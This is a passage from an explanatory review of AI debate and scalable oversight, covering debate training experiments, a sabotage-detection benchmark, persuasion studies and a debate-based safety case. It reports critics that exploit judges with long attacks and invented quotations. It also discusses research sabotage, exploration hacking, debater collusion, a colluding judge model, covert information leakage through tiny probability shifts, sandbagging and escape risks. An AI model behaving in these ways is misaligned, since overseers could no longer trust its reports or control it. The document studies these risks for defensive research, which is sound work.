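The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), provers became more accurate, but critics learned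 to win with spurious objections. The starting model in that experiment had already nearly mastered the problems.

The researchers also tried a much weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the prover had misread the question. Letting the prover reply made the verdicts more reliable, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations. A reply had not helped with the standard judge. The value of further rounds therefore seems to depend on how much the judge still gets wrong after the first criticism.

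False accusations by a critic mainly threaten completeness, since they make the judge reject correct solutions, but they also show how hard it can be to defend the truth. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The theorems assume that a debater who can identify an error can get the judge to see it, but in this test convincing the judge was a large part of the difficulty.

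### Detecting sabotaged research

All the tasks so far have answers that someone can check. Developers also hope to use AI models for safety research, and a model could sabotage that research by making choices that look like ordinary mistakes. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes Auditing Sabotage Bench, which contains nine machine-learning research projects and sabotaged variants of their code. An auditor has to identify the sabotaged versions.

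Neither the leading models nor people assisted by models reliably detected sabotaged codebases. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

These scores are a baseline that a debate protocol would have to beat. A critic could point the auditor to a suspicious choice, such as how the code filters its data, but the other side could defend almost any such choice as a reasonable design decision. Settling the dispute might require rerunning the experiment. A commenter on the same post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, added that the auditing models might not make an honest effort when a judgment is hard to verify, so their scores could understate their ability. With only nine underlying projects, a protocol would have to improve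 the scores considerably for its effect to be distinguishable from chance.

### Does persuasiveness favor the truth?

AI models are now better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

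The AI's advantage came from saying more. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a judge gives a verdict straight after the argument, before the effect has had time to fade.

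These conversations had no opponent, and policy opinions have no correct answer to score against. The conversations resemble consultancy and suggest that a consultant faces little penalty for making things up. Whether the same is true in debate depends on whether greater persuasiveness helps one side more than the other. Suppose the judge's choice follows the Elo formula from the previous section and the honest debater is rated 100 points higher, so it wins 64% of debates. If a better model raises both sides by 200 points, the honest side still wins 64%. If it raises the honest side by 250 and the dishonest side by 200, the honest side wins 70%.

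Studies disagree on whether debating skill favors the truth. Khan and colleagues found that their most persuasive debaters gained more when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and accuracy rose for both human and model judges. Arnesen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for trained debaters, but not for trained consultants. Kenton and colleagues found no such relationship in a 2024 study where the judge could see everything. Skill may favor the truth mainly when there is evidence to quote, because better debaters find more of it and there is less to find in support of a wrong answer.

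Writing more can also sway a judge without making the claims any truer. Word limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge in the 2026 training experiment, and they removed the AI's advantage over expert persuaders. An experiment with short turns may therefore be weak evidence about debates in which models can write as much as they like.

### Which results measure deception?

Only experiments in which someone had to defend a wrong answer are relevant to soundness. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge chose that answer.

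| Protocol and subject | Dishonest side | Judge | Wrong answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, hidden story | People | People | 40% |
| Debate, hidden story | People | People | 16% |
| Debate, hidden story | GPT-4 | People | 22% |
| Debate, unfamiliar facts | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 42% |
| Debate, unfamiliar facts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% |
| Debate, unfamiliar facts | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 10% |

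The questions and judges differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking of protocols. In the fourth row, for instance, 59% of the judges had chosen the false statement before reading any of the debate, so the debate reduced support for the dishonest side.

Each of these figures covers only one way of lying, averaged over questions the liar didn't choose, so none of them is a soundness error. The liars were also playing a role. Carro and colleagues required debaters to keep to an assigned line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. Every dishonest debater faced an honest opponent of about the same ability, which a real protocol has to provide.

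The code and puzzle experiments measure average accuracy on honest mistakes. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to testing soundness, since the prover's reward depended on convincing the judge, but the prover's easiest way to win was often to solve the problem. Even when the researchers told the prover to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The result is encouraging for that training setup, but it doesn't show how well the judge would do against a prover that gains only from false claims.

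Arnesen and colleagues come nearest to testing whether debate is sound against dishonest debaters. They trained debaters to win whichever side they were assigned, so the debaters spent half of their training defending wrong answers. Judges still became more accurate, and the dishonest side won less often as both sides improved. But the debates in this experiment were about a story, and the judge could trust every quotation from it.

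## Does a sound protocol produce an honest model?

Suppose an AI company has trained a model with a sound debate protocol and wants to use the model for research. The soundness theorem describes what happens when models play the debate game well, but the company needs to know how its own model will behave, including on work that nobody will fully check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what it would take to get from the theorem to a conclusion about the model's behavior. It is written as a *safety case*, which gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose.

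Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute imagine a model slightly better than people at AI research. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data center with no outside connection. It spends about 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

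The argument that this is safe has four claims:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game answers correctly in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

| Claim | What mathematics can contribute | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays well | A proof that good strategies exist within realistic limits on computing | Evidence that training found them |
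| Good play means correct answers | A proof that near-best play gives the same verdict as an exhaustive debate | Evidence that exhaustive debates reach the truth and that judges have no serious bias |
| Errors stay rare | A limit on the damage while retraining catches up | Checks that the retraining happens, and often enough |
| The setting tolerates errors | A calculation of how many errors to expect | An analysis of what harm the model could do with them |

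A soundness theorem therefore supports part of the second claim. If it covers debaters with limited computing power, it also supports part of the first. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, and they leave the evidence for several steps blank.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify systems after building them. In the safety-critical industries they borrowed the method from, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch does extend into deployment, but it names three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code and the model's escape from the data center) and works through only the first.

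### From the best strategy to a trained model

Two debaters are in *equilibrium* when neither can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy. A theorem about equilibrium applies to trained models only if training has brought them close to an equilibrium.

The company can tell that training has settled when rewards stop rising, but the reward curve is equally flat whether the models have found the best strategies or are stuck with poor ones. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak theoretical evidence that training would find the right equilibrium. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium quickly in games small enough to list every strategy in a table. But a language model's strategies don't fit in a table, and training finds them by making many small adjustments to the model.

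The company would also struggle to measure how close its models were to equilibrium. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the equilibrium theorem guaranteed that the prover's errors were below 5% only if both models were within 1/25,600 of their best possible payoffs. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating an average payoff that precisely takes about 6.6 million debates. Even then, the company would not know what the best strategies would have earned.

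### A first attempt to train the game

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published what they describe as the first complete attempt to train language models as a prover and an estimator. Both models started as copies of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset used in most debate experiments. The prover had to break down and defend the claim that a certain answer was right. At the end, a much stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the remaining claim by majority vote over several checks.

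Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth round, so at most 20 times.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest version took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims were barely related to each other, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

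The prover hardly changed in most of Guan and Hou's results, although their abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses". Under the protocol's payoffs, a prover that can tell whether a subclaim is true can win half the stake on every bet against an estimator that always answers 50%, but this prover didn't learn even that easy strategy.

Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. They blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training changes a model, rather than the size of the models. But they also list small models, short debates and the lack of any direct training in writing good subclaims among the likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these causes. A model that can't write relevant subclaims would fail at any game of this kind. The estimator also learned to match labels instead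 of minimizing the prover's winnings, so the game wasn't exactly the one in the theorem. And the experiment didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve, because it included no deliberately hidden flaws.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against prover-estimator debate in general. Kenton and colleagues' training on mathematics showed that larger models can learn simpler debate games. But the experiment does clearly illustrate that an incentive to play well doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to. Guan and Hou suggest building up to the full game in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the final judge is consistent, then get the prover to write coherent subclaims and train the estimator until its probabilities are accurate. After that, they would train the two together and finally test for hidden flaws.

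### Strategies the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occurs during training. Suppose a debater makes a certain winning objection in one debate in 10 million, and training lasts a million debates. There is about a 90% chance that the objection never comes up and is therefore never rewarded.

A model might also avoid a high-reward strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called *exploration hacking*. Ryd and colleagues' experiment showed that avoidance can prevent learning, whatever its cause. Rewarding correct answers taught their model nothing because it never gave a correct answer.

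A proof that debaters are honest in equilibrium does not guarantee that training will make them honest. In an equilibrium, neither debater could do better by switching to any other strategy, but training compares a debater's strategy only with the alternatives that the model tries. If neither debater ever tries honest play, both can settle into dishonest strategies that look like an equilibrium, even though honesty would have earned a higher reward.

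Two debaters could also cooperate. Suppose the prover gives a false answer and its opponent detects the flaw but doesn't point it out. In a zero-sum game, staying silent lowers the opponent's reward, and training would reinforce speaking up if the opponent ever did so. The silence can therefore last only if the opponent almost never speaks up. The rules of debate penalize cooperation, but they can't prevent it between models that are willing to give up reward. Debaters trained from the same model may have the same reasons to do so.

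People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so in the safety case a model imitates their judgments. Buhl and colleagues consider the possibility that this model deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Debaters would then be rewarded for winning false verdicts, and exploring thoroughly would only lead them to those verdicts sooner. Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests to show that the judge model isn't capable of this, but they don't know whether that would work for a model capable enough to judge the debates.

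To rule out exploration hacking, they call for *exploration guarantees*, evidence that a model isn't giving up substantial reward. Nobody yet knows how to get reliable ones. One idea is to generate many arguments with a trusted model, keep the best one and compare its reward with what the trained model earns. If the trained model does worse, it has probably left good strategies untried. But matching the trusted model doesn't prove that the trained model has tried everything.

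Another idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing well. The test gives false reassurance if both debaters are holding back.

Buhl and colleagues still prefer this approach to searching for signs that a model is scheming. Scheming is hard to define, whereas it is fairly clear what it means for a model to give up reward.

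### When good play leads to a wrong answer

Suppose training has worked and both debaters play almost perfectly. A theorem can show that their debate reaches the same verdict as an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. Buhl and colleagues can only hypothesize that the exhaustive debate would reach the truth.

A sound protocol may not produce an honest model, partly because people never see most of the argument. A prover could use "robust" to mean "works on new data" in one subclaim and "gives the same result twice" in another. Both subclaims could be true even if the conclusion doesn't follow, and a person who judges only one of them won't notice. Cross-examination would expose the change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine them.

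The judges may also share a consistent bias, which training would teach the model to exploit. Developers could test judges on mathematical questions with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may be less reliable on questions about research strategy. Nobody has established how much bias is too much.

### Correct arguments that serve another aim

The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. For example, a model asked which of two safety methods works better could make only true statements and name the right method, but choose its examples to make a third method look hopeless. The debate would still reach the right verdict.

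Holland and colleagues give a mathematical model of this freedom. A debater has a *task objective* Φ, such as winning the debate, and a *latent objective* Ψ, which is anything else it might want from the exchange. It maximizes the average of

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the importance of the latent objective, while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. Whenever several strategies win equally well, the debater can pick the one that best serves its other aim.

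Holland and colleagues work through a case using the 2023 debate protocol for human answers that vary, in which the debater states the probability of a "yes" at each step. The debater also aims to reveal a hidden fact Q, which has two possible values and is unrelated to the question. When the true probability is 50%, the debater states a slightly higher probability if Q is true and a slightly lower one if Q is false. The researchers measure how many bits of information about Q the judge's view of the debate contains, beyond what the question reveals. This amount grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, until Q is fully revealed. Small shifts don't affect the debater's chance of winning.

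For a task with sensitivity K = 1, the protocol allows an error of about 1/600 in each probability. A debater could therefore say 50.1% or 49.9% at every such step. Someone who sees only the resulting answers could guess Q by checking whether there were more yeses or noes.

| Steps with a true probability of 50% | Chance of guessing Q correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

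Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for discrepancies that persist over a sliding window of recent rounds, which may reveal shifts too small to notice in one round. This check requires more work from the judge and limits only this way of passing on information.

The result proves that a model can pursue a second aim under a sound protocol, but not that models do. It measures information rather than influence, and a judge who doesn't know what the tiny shifts mean won't change any beliefs because of them. The calculation doesn't cover the choice of examples or the order of presentation, which would probably affect people more. Holland and colleagues do cite research in which language models manipulated beliefs without stating anything directly false.

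### When are rare errors acceptable?

A model that was honest in training may behave differently on new tasks, or may have behaved well only to avoid being retrained. In the safety case, training therefore never stops. Debates evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the model after every k decisions. If L is the most damage that one decision can do and ε is the share of errors that remains in equilibrium, the total damage over T decisions is at most a constant multiple of

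L k √T + L ε T.

The first term covers the time retraining takes to correct new bad behavior, and the second covers errors that remain after training has worked. If k = 10 and ε = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, ignoring constants, and from then on the remaining errors account for most of the damage. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term.

Such a guarantee is useful when many errors have to combine to do serious harm. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions to produce a research paper, 1% of them are wrong on average, and it takes 30 wrong actions to sabotage the paper without detection. If errors are independent, 30 or more occur in about one paper in five million. But the average would also be 1% if the model took 30 wrong actions in every third paper and none in the others, enough to sabotage a third of its papers. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume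 that every error does as much harm as possible, but we can't tell from the expected number of errors how many could fall in the same paper.

A worst-case guarantee is much stronger here. Suppose a debate with fresh random choices exposes any wrong action with a probability of at least one half, and a single exposure stops the work. The chance of completing 30 wrong actions is then below one in a billion. Li and colleagues' protocol offers this kind of guarantee for stable arguments, provided the judge has no blind spot.

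If one error is enough to cause a catastrophe, retraining afterward would come too late, and even a very low error rate may be too high. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% over 10 million decisions, the chance per decision can be at most about one in a billion. Showing this by testing would take around three billion trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

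| Use | What one error could do | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting research ideas that people then test | Waste some time | Errors are rare on average |
| Grading answers to train another model | Little, unless the same error keeps recurring | Errors are rare on average and not systematic |
| Writing the code that secures the model's own data center | Give the model a way out | No single dangerous error passes |
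| Deciding whether a more capable model is safe to release | Approve a dangerous model | No single dangerous error passes |

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous systems will probably need the stronger guarantee, which their argument can't provide. They suggest holding debates on many possible actions before the model takes any of them. They also think people may be less likely to miss more serious errors, which would leave mostly harmless ones. They are far from confident in either idea.

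### Can AI models take over safety research?

Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems could do safety research under these low-stakes conditions and help make later systems safe. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively conceded that they will have to hand safety work to AI models once models start improving themselves. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks building a trustworthy model that matches human researchers is much easier than aligning a superhuman one directly.

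The sketch also gives several reasons why such research is harder to check than it looks. Good researchers learn from experience which experiments are worth running, and a debater may not be able to break that judgment into a chain of subclaims. A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement. The company would hold several debates on questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" and use the paper only if it passed every time. Repetition can catch a false claim that one debate missed by chance, but if a paper leaves out evidence and makes no false claims, passing it every time would be the correct result. Debating each action the model takes while preparing the paper would help somewhat, though Buhl and colleagues think other methods may be needed to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

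Resetting the data center is supposed to stop the model from spreading sabotage over many papers. But copies of the same model might make the same choices without communicating. Every paper could then be slightly misleading in the same direction.

Mistakes in research can also last a long time without coordination. Transformer cites a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud but helped guide the field for nearly 20 years. AI models could build on one another's results much faster. Each paper may be low-stakes when a model writes it, but the stakes rise when a company relies on the results to release a more capable model.

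Researchers disagree strongly about whether this plan can work for models much more capable than people. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the original debate proposal and the safety case, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning superhuman AI is extremely difficult. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of their 90-minute discussion, Yudkowsky expected the problem to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors", and Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement.

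The safety case doesn't settle the question, because it assumes the model isn't extremely superhuman. Some soundness theorems cover provers with unlimited computing power, but the rest of the argument doesn't. A much more capable model might find unknown biases in its judges, manipulate its own training or persuade the developers to give it more access. The argument also fails if the company skips the resets or retrains too rarely. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks that the company follows its own rules.

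The experiments Irving wants on obfuscated arguments would show whether the protocols work for people and current models. Good results would make the plan more credible, but a model hiding its abilities could also produce them.

Paul Christiano, another co-author of the debate proposal, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of an interview with him (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Patel writes that the hope is for AI models to find the solution themselves, in which case someone will have to check their work.
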